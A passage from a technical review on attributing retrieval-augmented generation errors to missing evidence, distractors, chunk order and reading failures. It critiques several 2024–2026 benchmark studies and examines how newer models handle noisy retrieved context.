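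Asking the same question without documents can show that the retrieved text led the reader to a wrong answer when it could have answered correctly from memory. When the original answer was correct, the same test can reveal a hidden retrieval failure like the one in the GDPR example. The instruction has to allow answers from memory, or the reader may decline questions it could have answered. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without documents but only 18.6% with them.

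It also helps to make the same changes to some prompts that already produce correct answers, because a new order could fix ten wrong answers and break twelve correct ones.

### Dividing up 100 wrong answers

Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers, and in 40 cases the prompt lacked some of the evidence. Adding the missing gold chunks fixes 25 of these. The other 15 are still wrong, as are the 60 that had all their evidence from the start, which leaves 75 wrong answers. Given only the gold chunks, the reader still gets 15 of these 75 wrong, so these are reading failures. The surrounding chunks must have caused the other 60.

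Swapping the distractors and reordering the chunks affect those 60 answers as follows.

| What fixes the answer | Answers |
|---|---|
| Swapping, but not reordering | 18 |
| Reordering, but not swapping | 10 |
| Either change by itself | 16 |
| Only both changes together | 8 |
| Neither, even together | 8 |

If the developer swaps first and keeps that change while reordering, the swap fixes 18 + 16 = 34 answers and the new order fixes another 10 + 8 = 18. If the developer reorders first, the new order fixes 26 and the swap fixes another 26.

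| Cause | Swap first | Reorder first |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 25 | 25 |
| Reading | 15 | 15 |
| Distractors | 34 | 26 |
| Order | 18 | 26 |
| Unexplained, perhaps length | 8 | 8 |

Both columns describe the same answers, but distractors look almost twice as harmful as order in one column and equally harmful in the other. Averaging the two sequences divides the errors fairly, with 30 attributed to distractors and 22 to order (game theorists call this the Shapley value). But the first table is more useful to a developer, because it shows that 16 answers need only the easier of the two repairs.

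The share of errors attributed to retrieval also depends on how they are defined. It is 40 if the developer counts every wrong answer with missing evidence, and 25 if the developer counts only those that adding the evidence would correct. Some of those 25 might also become correct if the model answered without documents. If the developer removed misleading chunks before adding evidence, some of these answers would count as distractor errors instead.

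### Errors despite complete retrieval

Xiong and colleagues sorted the errors in *U-NIAH* that occurred even though the retriever had found every needle. In some, the reader model omitted needles, invented items, or did both. In others, classed as self-doubt, it found some or all of the right items and then rejected them.

With fifteen needles, 86.9% of these errors were pure omissions, while with three, 51% involved invented items. Xiong and colleagues suggest that readers fall back on background knowledge when key information is scarce and noise is high. However, the three-needle question was the one about pizza, where background knowledge can interfere regardless of either.

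Longer lists also give a reader more chances to leave something out. If it reports each needle with 98% probability, independently of the others, it will omit at least one needle in 6% of answers when there are three and 26% when there are fifteen. Omissions would then make up more of the errors even if the reader handled each needle as well as it does in shorter lists.

The study summarises its findings as five error patterns.

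| Pattern | Condition | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval bottleneck | Retriever misses a needle | 10.18% of tests |
| Noise distraction | Noise ratio above 44% | Omissions rise by 33.53% |
| Noise critical | Long context and noise ratio above 97% | Inventions rise by 355.82% |
| Position-sensitive | Under 16K tokens, most-similar-last order | Omissions rise by 59.64% |
| Self-consistency | Small reader, over 16K tokens, most-similar-last order | Self-doubt reaches 11.30% |

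These percentages don't show which pattern matters most. The middle three are relative increases, so a rise of 355.82% could be from 1% to about 4.6% or from 10% to about 46%, while the last is a rate under the worst conditions.

As calculated earlier, the 10.18% matches the average share of all tests, including the many answered correctly, that had incomplete retrieval. It is not the share of errors that retrieval caused. If 30% of tests had an error, incomplete retrieval could have been involved in up to a third of the errors.

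### Are 44% and 97% tipping points?

Xiong and colleagues found both thresholds with a decision tree, which tries many cut-offs and keeps the one that best separates tests with few errors from tests with many. A decision tree can return a cut-off even when errors rise smoothly. The researchers also checked that the groups differed significantly, but this is weak support if they used the same tests to find the thresholds, because the decision tree had already picked the cut-off that made the groups differ most.

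The 44% threshold is just above the usual noise ratios for top-K retrieval. In the worked example with a 64,000-token source, noise ratios were 25% to 40% for top-K retrieval and 72% to 97% for the two filling methods. For sources of that length, any cut-off between 40% and 72% would split the prompts into the same two groups. These groups would also differ in prompt length, and perhaps in chunk order.

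Missing needles could also create part of the effect. If top-20 retrieval finds only 11 of 15 needles, each in a separate chunk, the noise ratio is 9/20 = 45%, and the answer will almost certainly omit something. Xiong and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such cases when they calculated the threshold.

Only the pizza question can cross the 97% threshold, unless the needles are bunched together, as they were at one of the ten depths. With its three needles in separate chunks, the noise ratio exceeds 97% when the prompt has more than 100 chunks, or about 60,000 tokens. Seven needles would require 234 chunks, or about 140,000 tokens, which is longer than any source in the experiment, and fifteen would require over 300,000 tokens. Inventions were already common for the pizza question, so the reported surge may come from the question and the long prompts more than from the noise ratio.

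A better test would keep the question and the prompt length fixed and raise the noise ratio in small steps. A real tipping point would appear as a sudden change between neighbouring steps. It should also recur with other questions.

### From failure points to losses at each stage

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of causes of wrong answers. It draws on three systems: a research assistant, a university tutor and a biomedical question-answerer tested on 1,000 questions.

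Three of their failure points keep the evidence out of the prompt. The collection may not contain it, the retriever may rank it below K, or a later step may drop it to save space. The first check above would not distinguish these failures, but they need different repairs. The fourth failure point is that the reader fails to extract an answer that is in the prompt, which they say typically happens when there is too much noise or conflicting information. The other three are answers in the wrong format, answers that are too general or too specific, and incomplete answers.

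Barnett and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurred, and their list of failures doesn't include chunk order. They also found that their automated grader was harsher than human raters. The raters weren't biomedical experts, so the grader may sometimes have been right.

*RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) describes a more recent tool with 23 failure labels in four families. The tool assigns each failure to the first family that fits, in the order abstention, retrieval, grounding and generation, and records a second family when several fit. Each label leads to a suggested repair, such as adding a reranker. Developers can then rerun the affected questions and compare the answers before and after the repair, which tests the diagnosis much as the procedure above does.

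On 100 artificial questions, the tool found 16 failures to repair with BM25 and 5 with an embedding model. It labeled seven of the BM25 failures as noisy retrieval, and none of the embedding-model failures. Two of the labels overlap, although they belong to different families. "Evidence ignored" (retrieval) and "underused evidence" (generation) both describe relevant text that the retriever found and the reader didn't use. A small model, Mistral 7B, both wrote and judged the answers.

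Counting how many questions are still answerable after each stage avoids some of these overlaps. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this for 500 SQuAD questions. Some answers were lost before the search began, because the software discarded very short chunks left over from splitting. This made 23 questions unanswerable with 80-token chunks, but only three with 140-token chunks.

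The table follows the questions through the later stages with 120-token chunks. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Stage | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever found a chunk from the right paragraph | 79.0 | 84.2 |
| Prompt contained the answer | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Reader gave an exact match | 49.6 | 19.6 |

Going from three chunks to five put the answer in more prompts but lowered the exact-match score by 30 points. Muthyam suggests that the extra context overloaded the reader model, or that the software cut off part of the prompt. Truncation seems more likely. The reader, FLAN-T5-base, is a small, older model with a limit of 512 tokens. The chunks alone could take up about 452 tokens, and the question came after them. If the software cut from the end, as is usual, some prompts may have lost part of the question.

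With 140-token chunks, exact match was 26.0% with four chunks but 45.4% with five, which also looks more like a technical fault than the effect of noise. Counting errors by stage would put all of these under "generation failures", so a developer should check the exact prompt the reader received before attributing the errors to the reader.

### Tracing each claim in an answer

Long answers are often partly right, so one label per answer loses information. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) splits both the answer and the reference answer into separate claims. A language model then checks whether each claim has support in the other answer and in the retrieved chunks. A chunk counts as relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference answer.

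These are the main measures, with averages over ten subject areas for GPT-4 and an embedding retriever called E5-Mistral.

| Measure | Definition | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | Reference claims that the chunks support | 83.5 |
| Context precision | Chunks that are relevant | 61.8 |
| Context utilization | Reference claims in the chunks that also appear in the answer | 60.4 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Answer claims that are wrong but that a relevant chunk supports | 28.9 |
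| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Answer claims that are wrong but that an irrelevant chunk supports | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Answer claims that are wrong and that no chunk supports | 5.7 |
| Self-knowledge | Answer claims that are right although no chunk supports them | 1.4 |

The retriever missed 16.5% of the reference claims. The reader left out about 40% of the claims it received, or roughly 33% of all reference claims, about twice the share lost in retrieval. With BM25, the losses were closer, at 26% in retrieval and about 29% in reading.

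The noise measures suggest that about three quarters of GPT-4's wrong claims came from relevant chunks. But a claim counts as wrong whenever the reference answer doesn't support it, so a true detail that the reference omits would count as noise sensitivity. Relevant chunks contain many such details. For six of the ten subject areas, GPT-4 also expanded short reference answers into longer ones, so the completeness of those references depends on how well it expanded them.

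These measures also show the trade-off between evidence and noise. When Ru and colleagues raised the number of retrieved chunks from 5 to 20, claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6%, while noise sensitivity rose only from 34.0% to 35.4%. The overall F1 score, computed from claims instead of words, rose from 51.7 to 53.4.

To check the method, annotators compared 280 pairs of answers. The overall score had a correlation of 0.62 with their preferences, compared with 0.70 between two annotators and 0.48 for the best rival method. That's good for ranking systems, but it doesn't establish where any particular claim came from. A chunk may support a false claim that the reader would have made anyway, and only a rerun without the chunk can show whether the reader still makes it.

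### Testing whether the evidence is sufficient

Without gold labels, a developer needs another way to tell whether the prompt contained enough evidence. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because Texas also has a Paris. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

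The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the supported answer to be true. If a chunk gave the wrong opening year for the Corvane Bridge, the context would still be sufficient. A wrong answer would then come from an error in the source document, which none of the six checks is designed to find.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels of whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 cases. Checking whether the context contained the known answer agreed in 81%. The sample is small, and results on MuSiQue raise doubts about the model's ratings for questions with several steps. Joren and colleagues used only the questions that the dataset's creators consider answerable from the supplied paragraphs, yet the model rated 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. Either the model is too strict on such questions or the gold paragraphs often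 lack a necessary link. In both cases, the number of errors attributed to retrieval would be very different depending on whether gold labels or a model's ratings were used.

Insufficient evidence doesn't always cause a wrong answer. The larger readers answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from memory, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the context filled a gap in the reader's knowledge without containing the whole answer, or one of the judging models made a mistake.

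Reader models are poor at detecting when the retrieved documents lack the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, instructed twelve models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of these questions, and some refused more than a quarter of the questions that did have enough evidence.

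Chen and colleagues built RINSE, which scores whether the retrieved chunks are sufficient before the answering model receives them. It combines three signals: whether the chunks cover every part of the question, whether any chunk contains a likely answer, and whether a small language model's internal state resembles its state when the evidence is sufficient. The test measures how often a sufficient set of chunks scores higher than an insufficient set from the same example, with ties counting as half. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.5 for chance. Its lowest result was 0.684.

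The comparison with GPT-6 Luna is a little unfair. That model gave only yes-or-no labels and tied on 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. If it tied on 40% overall, a score of 0.784 would mean it got about 97% of the remaining pairs right. Its errors may therefore come mostly from failing to separate the two sides, and only rarely from confusing them.

Tests of whether passages are sufficient to answer a question can also contain clues that reveal the label. Chen and colleagues report that on one dataset, a method that only counted the passages scored 0.891, because sufficient and insufficient sets usually differed in size. RINSE scored 0.926 on the same dataset, but 0.773 on pairs with equal numbers of passages, about the same as GPT-6 Luna.

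RINSE produces a score, so its user has to choose a cut-off. When Chen and colleagues used it to decide whether to call the twelve readers, the share of questions answered despite insufficient evidence fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share answered with sufficient evidence also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. The score is useful for flagging cases to inspect, but too unreliable to assign a cause to each one.

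### Evidence that the search never asked for

In systems where a language model writes several search queries in a row, evidence can also be missing because none of the queries looked for it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this case from one in which no query could have retrieved the evidence. The evidence is absent from the log in both cases, but only the second is a retriever failure.

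One question asks who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The original system focused on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and searched for his wife. The researchers then added a checklist of unanswered parts of the question, without changing the retriever or the collection. The new system searched for Frederick Douglass, the publisher, and found Helen Pitts Douglass. Since the same retriever returned the passage, the original system could have found it with a different query. If the new system had also failed, that would not have shown that the evidence was unreachable, because another query might have worked.

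Wei and colleagues tested both systems on 1,000 MuSiQue questions and gave each wrong answer the first label that fitted, in the order shown.

| Label | Original system | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | 81 | 91 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

Cases of missing evidence fell by 148, but total cases fell by only 18. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main problem has shifted from finding evidence to checking that there is enough of it.

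The labelling rules could have produced much of this shift. If the new system ticked off part of the question on its checklist too early, the mistake was labelled a reasoning error even when a passage was missing. The original system had no checklist, so the same mistake was usually labelled as missing evidence. If all 138 reasoning errors in the second column lacked a passage, missing evidence would have fallen only from 382 to 372. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may undercount premature answers by the original system. Reporting missing passages separately from the other labels would show how large the real improvement was.

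The labels also depend on matching each gold paragraph to a chunk by a 40-character string, which worked for 87.9% of paragraphs. If unmatched paragraphs counted as missing and matching failures were independent, about 23% of questions with two gold paragraphs and 40% of those with four would appear to lack evidence whatever the retriever returned. Missing evidence accounted for 62% of the original system's errors on two-step questions and 81% on four-step ones, and matching failures could explain part of that increase.

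Finally, 14% to 17% of the supposed failures were "judge errors", in which the output contained the accepted answer but the judge model marked it wrong. Some of these may be real failures, since an output can contain the accepted answer and still be wrong. Because roughly one case in seven is in doubt, it makes sense to read a sample of the answers marked wrong before looking for their causes.

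## Do larger and newer models still lose accuracy to noise and order?

Some of the strongest models of late 2026 lose only a few points of accuracy when a prompt contains a few irrelevant pages as well as the evidence. They lose roughly ten times as much when the evidence is missing. Within a generation, larger models usually handle noise better than smaller ones. Far less is known about the effect of order, because no published study appears to have varied chunk order for GPT-6, the Claude 5 series or Gemini 4.

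### Three pages from a long document

The best evidence comes from *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), for which people wrote 15,000 questions about charts, tables and page layouts in 5,859 PDFs and marked the pages containing the evidence. Nine models that can read images answered 1,452 of these questions. They received either the marked pages, the three pages that a retriever ranked highest in the document, or every page. A judge model gave each answer full, half or no credit.

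| Reader | Gold pages | Top three pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |

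Each page is one chunk. Most questions need a single page, so two of the three retrieved pages are usually noise. These noise pages come from the same document as the evidence and rank high for the question, so many are probably distractors.

Every model did worse with retrieved pages than with gold pages. To separate noise from missing evidence, Sourati and colleagues split the questions about multi-page documents by whether the top three retrieved pages included every gold page. GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models scored 1.9 to 4.2 points below their gold-page results when every gold page was included, and 35 to 39 points below when at least one was missing.

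By contrast, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 25.9 and 19.9 points, even with every gold page in the prompt. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

ColPali, the retriever used with the three newest models, found 82.9% of the gold pages, so it probably missed at least one on about a fifth of the questions. If so, 16% to 32% of these models' total accuracy loss occurred even though the retriever had found every gold page. For the two Gemini models, the share was 83% to 88%.

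Three pages make a short prompt, probably under 10,000 tokens, so these results can't show how 20 or 100 noisy chunks would affect accuracy. The all-pages setting can't show this either, because the models never had the whole document in one prompt if it was longer than eight pages. Instead, they read the pages in batches and then combined their findings. Reading every page this way raised the three newest models' scores by 2.8 to 4.3 points over top-three retrieval, even though the gold pages typically make up less than 2% of a document.

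Noise also accounts for a fairly small share of these models' errors. Claude Opus 5.5 fell 18.3 points short of a perfect score when given only the gold pages, and its score dropped another 6.9 points with retrieval.

### Are the Gemini results a matter of age?

The Gemini models received their pages from a different retriever, ColQwen2, so their comparison with the newest models isn't quite even. The choice of retriever is unlikely to explain much of the difference, though, because GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 also used ColQwen2 and lost only 4.7 and 3.9 points overall.

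The models' age doesn't explain the loss well either. Gemma 3 12B is also from 2025 and lost only 2.1 points, although its accuracy was lower to begin with. The Gemini 2.5 models may have been unusually weak at handling several page images at once. Sourati and colleagues used the same prompt and image resolution in both settings, and the gap disappeared on single-page documents, where both settings supplied the same page. Adding two blank pages to the gold page would show whether the content of the extra pages or just their number lowered accuracy.

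### Larger readers of the same generation

Comparing models from one family better isolates the effect of size. Besides the filling methods described earlier, Xiong and colleagues gave reader models the entire source text without retrieval. The table shows average judge scores out of 10 for sources of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Question | Qwen2.5 7B: whole text | Qwen2.5 7B: top-K | Qwen2.5 72B: whole text | Qwen2.5 72B: top-K |
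|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 needles | 7.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 7 needles | 7.7 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| 15 needles | 7.5 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Retrieval helped the small model on the first two questions by removing most of the irrelevant text. The large model scored at least 9.6 with all of that text in the prompt, so a shorter prompt could improve its score only slightly. Retrieval lowered its score by two points on the 15-needle question, most likely because the top 20 chunks left out some of the courses.

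As the noise ratio rose, the smaller readers omitted more needles and invented more items. The larger readers also invented more items, but their omissions rose less. The smaller readers were also far more prone to self-doubt and lost more accuracy when the most similar chunks came last. However, in Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B was less robust overall than the 8B version.

Newer Claude models show a similar pattern. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) cut long conversations to a quarter of their length and asked the models about a particular exchange. Ordinary cutting preserved that exchange in 26% of cases and lowered the scores of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet by 0.57 and 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cutting that always kept the exchange lowered them by 0.06 and 0.11. Removing most of the noise therefore didn't help the larger models, whereas the score of Claude Haiku, the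 smallest, rose by 0.20, though with 50 samples that gain could be chance.

### Why did DeepSeek-R1 do worse with retrieval?

Xiong and colleagues also built a harder test that included reasoning models. They hid the names of 15 first-year courses in passages about Starlight Academy. Each passage was longer than a 600-token chunk, so the software always had to split it. The filler was either unrelated essays or text about later-year courses and a rival school. These are the scores with the school-related filler.

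| Source length (tokens) | DeepSeek-R1: whole text | DeepSeek-R1: retrieved | GPT-4o mini: whole text | GPT-4o mini: retrieved | o3-mini: whole text | o3-mini: retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K–16K | 9.7 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 16K–32K | 9.3 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| 32K–64K | 9.3 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.3 |

In Xiong and colleagues' tests, only DeepSeek-R1's scores support their conclusion that reasoning models are unusually sensitive to distractors and poorly suited to RAG. Across both kinds of filler, o3-mini did better with retrieval than without it in seven of eight comparisons.

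Missing evidence can't be the main reason for R1's losses. All the models used the same retriever, and GPT-4o mini scored up to 9.4 with the retrieved chunks in this range, so most of the courses must have been in those chunks.

Distractors seem to have contributed to the loss, because R1 lost 3.0 to 3.6 points with the school-related filler but only 0.5 to 1.0 with the essays. Yet R1 scored at least 9.3 on the whole text, which contained the same distractors. Retrieval raised the share of similar text in long sources, but it also split the passages into fragments and reordered them.

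The shortest sources help distinguish between these explanations. If the retriever returned 20 chunks, as it did for the earlier 15-course question, the reader received the whole of any source up to about 10,000 tokens long. Retrieval could hardly have made such a prompt noisier, but R1 still lost 3.0 points on average in that range.

Lost context is therefore probably part of the cause. A fragment may name a course without the sentence that gives its year or school, which makes first-year courses hard to tell from the distractors. This would explain why fragments did more harm amid school-related text, but not why GPT-4o mini performed so well with them.

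R1's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for the longest sources, so it probably answered some prompts well and failed badly on others. Reading its answers could rule out a formatting fault like the one Mazuryk and colleagues found in Llama 3. Retrieving whole passages with the same distractors would then test the effect of splitting them.

### Where the answer stands within a passage

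The position of a sentence within a chunk might matter as well as the position of the chunk. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took passages that contained the correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one. They put the altered sentence at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, without changing the order of the documents. Readers were instructed to treat the documents as the primary source of truth. The table shows how often they adopted the wrong answer to trivia questions they had answered correctly without documents.

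| Reader | Beginning (%) | Middle (%) | End (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 19.1 |
| Four open models with 7–9 billion parameters (average) | 34.5 | 34.1 | 42.5 |

Across all fifteen systems, a false statement misled most often when it came at the end of the passage. A separate check with two models supports part of this pattern. Under the same instruction, a false statement at the end misled the models 10 to 11 points more often than one in the middle and about 7 points more often than one at the beginning. The difference between the beginning and the middle could be due to chance.

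Position within a chunk made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.6 adopted wrong answers. The instruction had a much larger effect, cutting the share of wrong answers adopted from about 20% to 8% when it allowed the model to prefer its own knowledge. With the unaltered passages, GPT-5.6's accuracy was also steady across the three positions, at 91.1%, 90.6% and 91.4%. These results concern placement within a chunk, so they can't show whether the order of chunks affects the same models' accuracy.

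The order of passages can matter a great deal when one of them is false, at least for smaller models. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters a gold passage and a false one, again on questions the models already answered correctly. The false passage misled them in 38.1% of cases when it came first and 3.9% when it came second. The question came before both passages, so the first passage was also nearer to the question. When the gold passage was present, true statements about the wrong year, place or person misled the models in 0.9% of cases.

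### More text for 2026 models

Several smaller tests used models released shortly before the newest ones. Most found that extra text did little harm, and one found that it clearly helped. *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026) gave Grok 4.3 between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of retrieved text for each of 89 questions.

| Retrieved text (tokens) | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
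| Accuracy (%) | 42.7 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 67.4 |

The small drop at the end is a difference of two questions. The pattern looks like the rise and flat middle seen in earlier tests that varied K, with no clear decline by 32,000 tokens.

Search agents, which write their own queries and choose which results to open, gained little from longer result lists. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), increasing the number of results per search from 5 to 20 raised the recall of gold documents by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5. The agents, built on Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, opened gold documents no more often, so they may never have read much of the extra evidence.

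The type of distractor made no clear difference in *GraphNIAH*, where GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 41% and 50% across five types. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models from three companies and found that reordering the retrieved facts changed the score by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with 200 facts in the prompt. But each fact was a short database statement, which is much easier to read than a 600-token chunk.

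Other results suggest that noise still lowers accuracy somewhat. In *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026), a test of memory for earlier spoken conversations, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 59.4% to 52.5% as the number of irrelevant conversations rose from three to ten. GPT-5.5 showed no steady trend, and each model was run only once. Similar documents also lowered the scores of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3 in the tests by Luo and colleagues described earlier.

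Large open models seem to do much worse over long searches. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that the accuracy of GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 397B and two others dropped sharply as their search histories grew. They often gave up long before their context windows were full. However, hard questions take longer to research, so accuracy would fall with search length even if the accumulated text did no harm.

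### Steady averages can hide changed answers

Noise can change a model's accuracy on individual questions even when its average accuracy barely changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of them. But on three of the four, its accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, after a correction for random variation between runs. Gains on other questions cancelled out these losses. Some gains and losses also cancelled out when Cao and colleagues varied K and chunk order.

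GPT-5.4 was less stable and lost 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of one benchmark. Letting it reason briefly before answering removed much of the instability. The affected questions differed between models, so a developer can't find one model's fragile questions by testing another. None of these prompts contained retrieved evidence, and the effect could be smaller when the prompt contains the answer.

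### What remains untested on the newest models

*VELD-QA* appears to be the only published study that measures how retrieved noise affects GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5.5 models. It doesn't compare distractors with random pages, put a long document in a single prompt or change the order of the pages. No comparable test seems to exist for Gemini 4.

New controlled experiments still tend to use small reader models. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026) tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With neutral filler, four of the five answered at least 97% of questions correctly. When statements worded like the evidence replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. For *MisleadQA*, Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help word the passages, and both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check the questions, but did not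 test either model on it.
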